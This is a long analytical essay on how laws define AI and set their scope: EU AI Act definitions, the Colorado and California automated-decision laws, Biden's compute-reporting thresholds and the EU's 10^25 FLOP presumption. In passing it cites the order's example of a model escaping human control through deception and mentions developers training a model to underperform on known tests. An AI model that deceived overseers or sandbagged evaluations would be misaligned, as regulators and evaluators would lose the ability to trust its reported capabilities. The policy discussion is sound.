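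That judgment seems fair for borderline cases, though the guidelines settle many easy ones, such as spam filters and sales charts. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission rules out an exhaustive list and wants regulators to assess each system individually. In Kaplow's terms, the definition is a standard, so a company with an unusual product has to pay for legal analysis and may still be wrong.

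### How the EU narrows the law by use

The European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to be subject to no duties under the Act, which would make the uncertainty matter less. The Act bans a few practices, requires disclosure that some systems are AI, and reserves its longest list of duties for "high-risk" systems. It regulates general-purpose models separately.

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. First, it may be a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, or such a product itself, as with some medical devices. Second, its provider may intend it for one of the uses in Annex III, which include ranking job applicants, grading students, judging creditworthiness and assessing evidence in criminal cases. A system with an Annex III use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural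 task. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

The test depends on intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions and marketing. The same image-recognition software could be subject to high-risk duties if it is intended to identify suspects, but not if it is intended to sort holiday photographs. A regulator can check a stated purpose from documents more easily than it can check whether a program infers. But a provider has some freedom in how it describes its product, much as a chip maker can choose whether to market a chip for data centers.

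The duties for Annex III systems have not started. They were due on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, the "AI Omnibus", moved the date to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reports. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, and also added to the list of banned practices. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the Act keeps its risk-based approach. Employers and banks therefore have about sixteen more months before misjudging whether their software meets the Article 3(1) definition can expose them to high-risk duties.

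### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, combined both kinds of test. It borrowed the OECD's description of an AI system and classified a system as high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision was one that seriously affected someone's access to things like a job, a loan, housing or health care. Developers and users of high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

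The law never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, challenged it in federal court. The court blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general, Phil Weiser, had also said that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14 (Colorado Department of Law, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*). The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit might delay it.

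The new law imposes lighter duties. According to Morrison Foerster, the legislature dropped the risk assessments and the duty of care but kept notices and explanations for the people affected. The law also no longer uses AI as its basic category. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates "automated decision-making technology", defined as technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The definition does not mention learning, inference or autonomy.

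Without further limits, this definition would cover a pocket calculator, and the legislature excluded calculators by name. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, counts sixteen exclusions, which also include spell-checkers, firewalls and databases. The exclusion for spreadsheets again depends on technique. Spreadsheets are exempt if they need human analysis and do not use "machine learning, foundation models, or large language models". A loan officer who keeps a logistic regression formula in a spreadsheet must therefore still decide whether logistic regression counts as machine learning.

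Two more conditions narrow the law's scope the most. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The technology must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. The 2024 law had a broader test. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a system was a substantial factor under that law if it assisted the decision and was capable of altering it.

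### How much influence is material?

The legislature let the attorney general clarify "materially influence", and in August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards. Under Standard 1, an output's influence is minimal only if its effect is trifling, even when other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, its influence is minimal if the output was not a substantial factor, which may be the case when independent information played a significantly larger role.

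Suppose a loan officer reads an applicant's whole file, gives the software's score perhaps a fifth of the weight, and refuses the loan. The decision would probably fall under Standard 1 but not Standard 2. If it is not covered, the applicant has no right under this law to an explanation or a human review. But the officer cannot really measure how much weight the score had, and the applicant has no way to dispute the officer's estimate.

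Both versions address this with a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless the affected party proves otherwise. The department would presume material influence if the output was about the individual, the decision-maker saw it (or the software used it to filter what the decision-maker saw), and the outcome agreed with it. In Standard 2, the company could rebut the presumption by showing that someone with the necessary knowledge and authority independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the same result.

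The department chose Standard 2 for its draft of October 6, 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, but asked the department to delete the condition that the outcome agreed with the output. Crenshaw argued that a careful reviewer and an accurate program will often agree, so agreement does not show that one influenced the other. This is true, but the company can rebut the presumption, and it has the records of how it decided. If the department deleted the condition without a substitute, the attorney general would have to prove what a loan officer was thinking. New York City's hiring law has much the same weakness.

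Crenshaw also asked the department to exempt tools that apply fixed cutoffs, such as rejecting every application below a set income, because they exercise no discretion. This exemption would bring back a distinction between rules and inference that the legislature left out of its definition. The argument for telling applicants about the software is at least as strong for these tools as it is for others, because nobody exercises discretion over an application that falls below the cutoff.

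California's rules on automated decisions, which also start to apply on January 1, 2027, are narrower. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a human reviewer understands the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. California also exempts businesses with less than about $28 million in annual revenue, unless they handle or sell enough personal data. Colorado has no size test and covers nonprofits, so a small charity that screens job applicants with software could have duties there but not in California.

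### Does a law need to define AI?

Before most of these laws existed, legal scholars had warned against defining AI. Schuett proposes that legislators begin with a particular risk and ask which property of a system causes it. Biased loan decisions come from using scores to judge people, and a law can name that use directly. When the risk is behavior that nobody can explain, the cause is closer to the technique, so no single definition of AI would fit both risks.

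In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley doubt that a right definition of robots or AI exists, because the technologies are too varied and change too quickly. They argue, for example, that California defined "bot" so broadly that the word might cover a person with a smartphone. Their main advice is to regulate conduct rather than things ("verbs, not nouns"). Where a law has to tell machines from people, they want courts to decide case by case. If a written definition is needed, they want regulators to write it, so that it can be temporary.

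This advice works well for harms that do not depend on the tool. An employer who discriminates breaks the law whether a neural network or a manager rejects the applicant, and Colorado's new law leaves that liability in place. The advice works less well for duties about the tool itself. Colorado requires developers to describe training data and known limitations, and companies to tell consumers which program and version they used. Nobody can comply with such duties without knowing which programs they cover, so a law that imposes them has to define its scope, even if it never uses the word "AI".

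A law can define AI loosely if another condition limits what the law covers. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes Colorado's and California's rules as applying according to how people use a system, not how they build it. This protects most developers from vague wording, because their programs have no regulated use. It gives much less protection to banks, insurers and employers, which have relied for decades on the simple statistical methods that the EU's definition handles badly.

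Colorado's broad definition with a list of exclusions is therefore probably better for decisions about individuals. A person refused a mortgage has the same interest in an explanation whatever mathematics produced the score. However, this approach shifts the uncertainty from what the program is to what role its human user plays.

### Applying the definitions to the four test cases

The bank's logistic regression learns from data, so it fits the US definition of 2018. The EU's Act lists its use as high-risk, but the program may not be an AI system if a court adopts the broad reading of the guidelines. In that case, a competitor that scored the same applicants with a neural network would have all the high-risk duties, and the bank would have none. Colorado's law covers the bank if the score materially influences its decisions. It lets a lender use the notices that federal credit law already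 requires, as long as they contain what Colorado requires.

A general-purpose model is an AI system under both the US and EU definitions once a developer has built it into a product such as a chatbot. In the EU, it becomes high-risk if a provider intends it for a listed use. Colorado's law excludes a chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. A developer can therefore stay outside the law largely through its marketing and terms of use. But if an employer still uses the chatbot to rank job applicants, the employer intends it for consequential decisions, so the exclusion does not apply and the employer must give the required notices.

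Both laws treat the smaller, distilled model the same as the large one, because neither law's definition depends on the amount of computation. This is sensible for hiring or lending, where a small model can harm an applicant as much as a large one. But it also means these definitions cannot single out the few models that might help someone build a weapon.

None of these definitions covers the cluster of 100,000 chips. The European Commission counts processors and memory as part of the "machine" in an AI system, but chips without a model don't infer anything or produce output about any person. An operator that only rented out the chips would have no duties under the EU's high-risk rules or Colorado's law, even if all its customers did.

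## Training compute becomes a legal trigger, 2022 to 2024

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could draft contracts, debug software and explain organic chemistry. Laws that define their scope by use are poorly suited to such a general-purpose model, because its developer has no particular purpose to declare and people who want help with a weapon or a cyberattack will not disclose their intent. A duty to test for those dangers has to fall on the developer, preferably before release. Legislators therefore needed a way to identify the few models that warranted testing.

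Training compute became the leading candidate for a legal trigger in 2023. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, OpenAI suggested in May that oversight of very powerful AI could start at a threshold of capability or of "resources like compute". Three days later, Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today". Researchers proposed a national registry of large models in July and identity checks on cloud customers in October.

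### Why count operations?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defense of using training compute as a legal trigger. Lennart Heim also co-wrote *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, so the two works largely agree and should not count as independent support.

Supporters' most practical argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can tell before training whether a model will cross one. Training a leading model often takes tens of thousands of chips and millions of dollars, so its developer works out the number of operations in advance. A law can then impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft.

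Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so an outsider can use the bills to check how much computing power went into training a model without seeing its training data or design. Capability test results are harder to check because there is no agreed way to run the tests, and small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score. It is also much harder to prove that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one.

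Compute is expensive too, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most start-ups without a separate test of company size.

Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. A developer might train a model to do badly on a known test while keeping its real abilities, but a developer who cuts training compute usually gets a weaker model. They limit this claim to a fixed model design and training method. This limit matters because the company in the test cases that distills a large model into a small one changes the method, and gets much of the large model's ability with 10^24 operations. Heim and Koessler regard better methods as ordinary progress, not evasion. That is fair to developers, but a regulator who relies on training compute would still miss the small model.

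### How to estimate training compute

A developer can estimate the total from the design of the model. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (in practice, per weight) to make a prediction, namely a multiplication and an addition. It performs about four more per parameter to work out how to correct the model. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore:

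C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that works out to about 3.8×10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the US figure of 10^26. A model of the same size would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US figure.

The second method starts from the hardware, so it also works for someone who knows nothing about the model's design:

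C = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training software achieves. In an example from Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9×10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, it would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26 operations.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used this method to calculate the cost of training a model at each of the two thresholds. He assumed Nvidia's newer H100 chip with a peak of 2×10^15 operations per second, 40 percent utilization and a price of $2 per chip-hour. Each chip then performs 2.88×10^18 operations an hour.

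| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Cost of chips | Cost with half as much again for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3.47 million | $6.9 million | $10.4 million |
| 10^26 | 34.7 million | $69.4 million | $104 million |

These figures cover one training run and exclude the cost of staff and most experiments. Clark thought that by March 2024 very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many had spent more than $10 million. Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate more companies than it expected.

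Both methods leave some room for argument. The H100's data sheet gives a peak of 3,958 trillion operations per second, but this assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the arithmetic. Developers can rarely use sparsity in training, so Clark halved the figure. The peak also depends on how many bits are used to store each number, and Clark's figure is for 8-bit arithmetic. A developer who counted each combined multiplication and addition as one operation, instead of two, would halve the total again.

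It is also unclear when training ends. After the main run, called pre-training, developers usually train a model further, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to the compute, and other companies may fine-tune the same model many times, so a complete count would need constant updating. Yet fine-tuning and other improvements can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and counting the extra operations would barely reflect this gain. Heim and Koessler suggest lowering the threshold, perhaps by a factor of ten, to allow for it.

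One view is that the exact counting method is not critical, because the compute used in training has been growing about fourfold a year. This is true for most developers, who are nowhere near the threshold, but less so for a company planning a run of 9×10^25 operations, which could end up on either side of 10^26 depending on the counting rules.

### A filter for closer examination

Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute predicts a model's errors, errors predict its abilities, and abilities predict risk, but each prediction is imprecise. If each of these three correlations were 0.8, an illustrative figure, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

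They conclude that the cruder a metric is, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. A law can reasonably require developers whose models exceed a compute threshold to notify the government, test the models and assess their risks. It can also require precautions such as tight security, as long as developers may drop them if tests show little danger. Any lasting restrictions should depend on the test results. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses contaminated sites in a similar way, carrying out a full study only if a pollutant exceeds a set concentration.

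They think most AI law should not depend on compute at all. The bank in the test cases, for example, should fall under laws about how AI is used.

Compute thresholds had prominent critics. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who asked what would happen if it took a model trained with 10^26 operations to "cure cancer". The computer scientist Sara Hooker, of the AI company Cohere, saw "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite, of the AI company Hugging Face, said the metric was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models.

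Horowitz's objection has little force against a duty to report, because reporting would not stop anyone from training the model. Hooker's objection is more serious, since nobody has shown that danger begins at a particular number of operations. Heim and Koessler do not claim that it does. Their disagreement with Hooker is about whether a crude filter is better than the alternatives, and the answer depends partly on how well compute continues to track capability.

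Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the filter, arguing that if governments relied instead on tests of dangerous capabilities, every developer would have to run them, and many start-ups could not afford to. The article also rejects filters based on users or spending, because they track performance less well and many can be measured only after release. This argument is convincing for the number of users but less so for spending, because a developer sets its computing budget before training, and by Clark's arithmetic the budget rises in proportion to the number of operations.

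### Where to put the line

In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler set out three options. A threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 operations would cover only models larger than existing ones, and the abilities of these larger models were the hardest to predict. One between 10^25 and 10^26 would include the leading models of the day, so governments could check what companies said about those models. One between 10^24 and 10^25 would give a wide margin of safety but burden many developers whose models turned out to be harmless. A much lower threshold would soon become unmanageable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts more than 200 models above 10^23 operations, compared with two in 2017.

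A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million would cost $7 million about seven years later, so the threshold might need to rise to avoid covering much smaller companies. But developers also learn to train more capable models with the same compute, so dangerous models may eventually appear below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it.

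Some researchers would count "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better training methods, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but there is no agreed way to calculate it. Whoever has the authority to change the threshold will probably have to weigh these considerations case by case, as officials did with supercomputers.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2023), published it two days later. The order combined a capability definition with a compute threshold. Its main category was the "dual-use foundation model", which has at least tens of billions of parameters, learns from broad data, generally without human labels, and works in a wide range of contexts. To qualify, a model also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious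 risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples of such dangers:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- escaping human control through deception or concealment

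A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. This was sensible because users sometimes get around safeguards, and anyone who holds the weights may be able to remove them.

A developer could hardly apply this definition before training, because it would have to predict the model's performance and guess how much modification counted as easy. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

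The capability definition described what worried the government, but in the meantime companies used the compute threshold to determine whether they had to report. The order counted "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid the threshold by training with whole numbers. The EU's AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler prefer the American wording because developers may change the kind of arithmetic they use.

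Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about current and planned training, how they protected the training process and the weights, and who owned and held the weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. The order did not require a license or give officials the power to stop training. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense.

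### The lower threshold for biology

The biological threshold was a thousandth of the general one, and the usual arguments for counting compute are much weaker at that level. A run of 10^23 operations takes about 35,000 chip-hours, which costs roughly $70,000 at Clark's prices. Many university laboratories could afford that, so the threshold does not single out rich companies.

The biological threshold may not single out dangerous models. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a threshold makes sense for specialized biological tools, because data quality matters more for them and there is little evidence that their performance rises predictably with compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and changed much of biochemistry, took only a few weeks to train on 16 specialized chips. It adds that officials would find it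 hard to verify what share of a model's training data was biological, and the order did not define "primarily". By July 2024, only one model's estimated training compute exceeded the biological threshold.

### The cluster test

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power, whether or not they trained a model on it. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

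At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40 percent utilization, it would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A reportable cluster could therefore train a reportable model in about a month. A cluster half as fast would not have to be reported, but it could train the same model in 58 days at the same utilization, and the developer would then have to report the model.

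ABC News mistook the model threshold for a speed, 10^26 operations "per second", which would take a million of these clusters.

Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules do not cover the operator of 100,000 chips in the test cases, but this order could have imposed duties on it. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, the cluster reaches exactly 10^20. But the order did not specify the bit length of the numbers used in those operations, and many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. An operator with 60,000 such chips might be above the threshold if 8-bit operations are counted and below it if 16-bit operations are counted. The 2022 chip export rule avoided this problem by multiplying speed by bit length.

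### The reporting rule of 2024

On January 26, 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any qualifying cluster, that they had under way or planned within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions.

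The draft settled several counting problems. It counted a combined multiplication and addition as two operations and measured a cluster's speed "without sparsity", but it still did not specify bit length. It defined training to include fine-tuning, contrary to Heim and Koessler's advice, and left biological models to a separate survey.

The bureau proposed raising the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. Its proposal also dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single data center, so an operator could not have avoided the rule simply by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings.

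The order had covered models based on the total computing power used to train them, while the draft covered a "training run" above 10^26 operations, which may have opened a new gap. A developer who trained one model in two stages of 6×10^25 operations each might have argued that neither stage was reportable. The draft defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, which does not settle whether two stages count as one run or two.

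### How the government arrived at 10^26

Neither the order nor the proposed rule explains why the threshold is 10^26. The bureau observed only that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Although the bureau had surveyed the industry in January, it gave a wide estimate of how many companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters, between zero and 15.

The best available explanation for the 10^26 threshold is that officials wanted a round number slightly above the compute used to train existing models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts 10^26 at roughly five times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Some earlier proposals had recommended covering only models trained with more compute than any already in use, and suggested a threshold of 10^26 or 10^27. According to ABC News, people who had worked on such rules called the thresholds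 an imperfect starting point for separating the best current systems from the next generation.

Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* calls the threshold "arbitrary". It is, in that no known danger begins at 10^26 rather than at 5×10^25. But if the aim was to learn about new models before anyone else used them, it was reasonable to set the threshold just above the compute used for existing models. With compute growing fourfold a year, developers would cover the fivefold gap and reach the threshold in about 14 months.

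Officials had set the supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s in a similar way, slightly above the machines that manufacturers were about to sell. They wanted to exempt those machines, whereas the 2023 threshold was meant to cover the next generation of AI models.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

A foreign developer could avoid both export controls and reporting duties by renting American chips over the internet. On January 19, 2021, President Trump had signed Executive Order 13984, which aimed to make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers because hackers were renting American servers. Biden's order extended that plan to cover large training runs.

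The Commerce Department proposed a rule for both purposes on January 29, 2024. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to set up written programs for identifying foreign customers. Biden's order had listed the information resellers should keep, including a customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses. Cloud companies would also have to report any foreign customer they knew was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

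Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the rule's broad definition of such a model might capture all sufficiently large models, and noted that the Secretary of Commerce would set the technical details later. Under a temporary test in Biden's order, a model counted if it needed more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster that met the 10^20 test.

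The cloud companies' reporting duty applied only when both the model and the cluster exceeded their computing thresholds. A foreign customer could therefore rent a cluster slightly below 10^20 operations per second, train for slightly longer, and produce an identical model that the cloud company did not have to report. Nvidia had escaped the first AI chip rule in a similar way, by slowing its chips' connections. The duty on American developers had no such gap, because exceeding either threshold triggered it.

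Relying on cloud companies to report on their customers has another limit. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that each company sees only its own customers' usage, so a customer can divide work among several providers without any one of them seeing all of it. Dividing a single large training run this way is technically difficult, but running the smaller jobs around it at separate companies would be easier.

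### What ended in January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation ended the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, its interim thresholds and its instruction to collect reports before the Commerce Department had completed the reporting rule. That month Trump also signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

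The plan for identifying cloud customers rested on a separate order, which Trump had issued in 2021. A presidential notice in the Federal Register in March 2026 confirmed the revocation of Biden's order but still listed the 2021 order among the measures against foreign cyberattacks. The revocation therefore removed the order that had called for reports on training runs but left a legal basis for identity checks. The proposed rule on those checks had made little progress. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, still classed it as a proposal in text collected in March 2025.

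Ansari credits Biden's order with showing that governments can run a reporting system based on compute. The evidence for this is thin, because the system had produced only one survey and a draft rule when it ended. Ansari also acknowledges that the government relied on the companies' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them. The order's most lasting contribution was probably its 10^26 threshold, which state legislators later used in their own laws.

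## The European Union's combination of capability and compute

The US threshold lost legal force in January 2025, and a lower one in the EU's AI Act began to apply that August. The Act treats 10^25 FLOP as evidence that a model is among the most capable of its time. The legal test is capability, so a developer whose model exceeds the threshold may try to prove that the model is not that capable.

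### Two classes of model

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", performs many different tasks competently and can be built into many other products. Its provider, usually the developer, must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties.

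The Act places additional duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", including open-source models. Providers must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. Article 3(65) links systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

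A model can therefore have high-impact capabilities when it is released and no longer have them a year later, even though it hasn't changed, because competitors have released better models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the class may change with the state of the art and as society adapts to more advanced models. This makes sense for fraudulent emails, which people and filters can learn to recognize, but less sense for biological weapons, because a model that could help someone build one would be no safer after a better model appeared. The definition is also narrow if taken literally, because it excludes models slightly behind the most advanced ones. The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* to include systems up to a year behind avoids that problem.

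### The negotiations of 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use. The member governments and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025), but they disagreed about which models it should cover.

In June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on all foundation models, with no compute threshold. Supporters argued that a company building on a model cannot fix faults that come from the model's training. That autumn Spain, which was chairing the governments' talks, proposed heavier duties for only the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for any foundation model. They argued in a joint paper that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany also had young companies to protect, Mistral AI and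 Aleph Alpha, which were trying to catch up with American developers.

The compromise of December 2023 placed light duties on developers of all general-purpose models and heavier ones on developers of the most advanced. The threshold for the heavier duties, 10^25 floating-point operations, was about half the compute that OpenAI was thought to have used to train GPT-4, so it covered a model already on the market. A threshold of 10^26, as in Biden's order, would have exempted practically every model then in use, while 10^24 would have covered many developers beyond the handful the Commission had in mind.

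### Notifying the Commission and rebutting the presumption

Article 51 puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission had not yet specified those tools when it published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* in July 2025. Classification therefore depends mostly on Article 51(2), which presumes high-impact capabilities when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP.

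The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will be met. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission then; otherwise, they must keep counting compute during training and afterwards.

Along with the notification, the provider may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the provider bears the burden of proof. The most direct argument is that the model does not match the most advanced ones, which the provider can support with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is unfinished. The European Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the case should be easier to make for a model at 1.1×10^25 than for one at 10^26. Like Biden's order, the Commission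 does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model from the systemic-risk class.

The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, so filing a weak argument does not delay them. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Making the argument early is hard, though, because the provider has to predict the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet.

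A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can still have high-impact capabilities. If a provider used 5×10^24 operations to train a model as capable as the leading ones, the duties for systemic risk would apply. Article 52, read by itself, would also require the provider to notify the Commission. But under the guidelines, until the Commission adopts further criteria, providers have to notify it only if they exceed the compute threshold or make a large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The provider in this example would therefore have to manage systemic risks without having to notify the Commission.

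### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can deal with such a model by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
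- training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks, ability to learn new tasks, autonomy and access to tools
- reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end-users

The annex does not set minimum scores or weights, so it works as a standard, in Kaplow's sense, alongside the numerical rule in Article 51(2). It also lets the Commission consider a model's popularity, but it is unclear whether popularity alone could justify designating a mediocre model. Article 3(65) describes systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, while recital 111 of the Act's preamble treats reach as a separate ground. A company would have a reasonable case for challenging such a designation in court.

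A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, according to its *Article 52* page. The Commission's public account of the first year, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes information from providers and "technical compliance dialogues" with them, but does not name any model that a provider notified or that the Commission designated, or any rebuttal.

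### The indicator of 10^23 FLOP

The Act sets no compute threshold for the broader class of general-purpose models, so the Commission set one in its guidelines. A model probably belongs to the class if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, including speech and computer code, or turn text into images or video.

The Commission based this figure on recital 98, which associates generality with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. It estimated the compute used for eight models of roughly that size and got between 7.5×10^22 and 6.5×10^23 FLOP. The figure matches the recital only loosely. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the figure, and another has only 600 million but exceeds it because its developer trained it on far more text.

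The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its original examples, which were academic or non-profit research models, did not represent the models it wanted to cover. The higher figure still covers at least 201 models, and possibly another 126, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI cited in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

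The indicator has exceptions in both directions. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP generates text, but it is outside the class if it can do nothing else. Chess and weather models are also outside the class, regardless of their training compute. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still belongs to the class if it is unusually versatile. These guidelines, like those on Article 3(1), are not binding, and in a dispute the wording of Article 3(63) would outweigh the indicator.

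### What counts as cumulative compute

Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The European Commission interprets this as all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Counts toward the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and fine-tuning | Tests and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
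| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training the parent model in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers during training |
| | Experiments that contribute only through lessons for the researchers |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts toward the training total. Otherwise, the total could leave out a lot of compute that developers use to prepare data before training. Every operation counts equally, whatever its bit length, whereas the US government had left open whether bit length matters for clusters.

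The exception for distillation is harder to defend, since much of the small model's ability comes from the computation used to train the large one. A company that buys access to another company's model usually cannot find out how much computation went into it, so leaving that amount out of the count is practical. But the exception also covers a company that trained both models and knows both totals. Such a company could keep the large model to itself and sell only the small one, whose count would be far below the threshold.

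The Commission allows estimates to be wrong by up to 30 percent. A provider that reports 8×10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04×10^25, slightly above the threshold. This margin helps developers that must estimate before training, but it leaves unclear whether some models close to the threshold exceed it.

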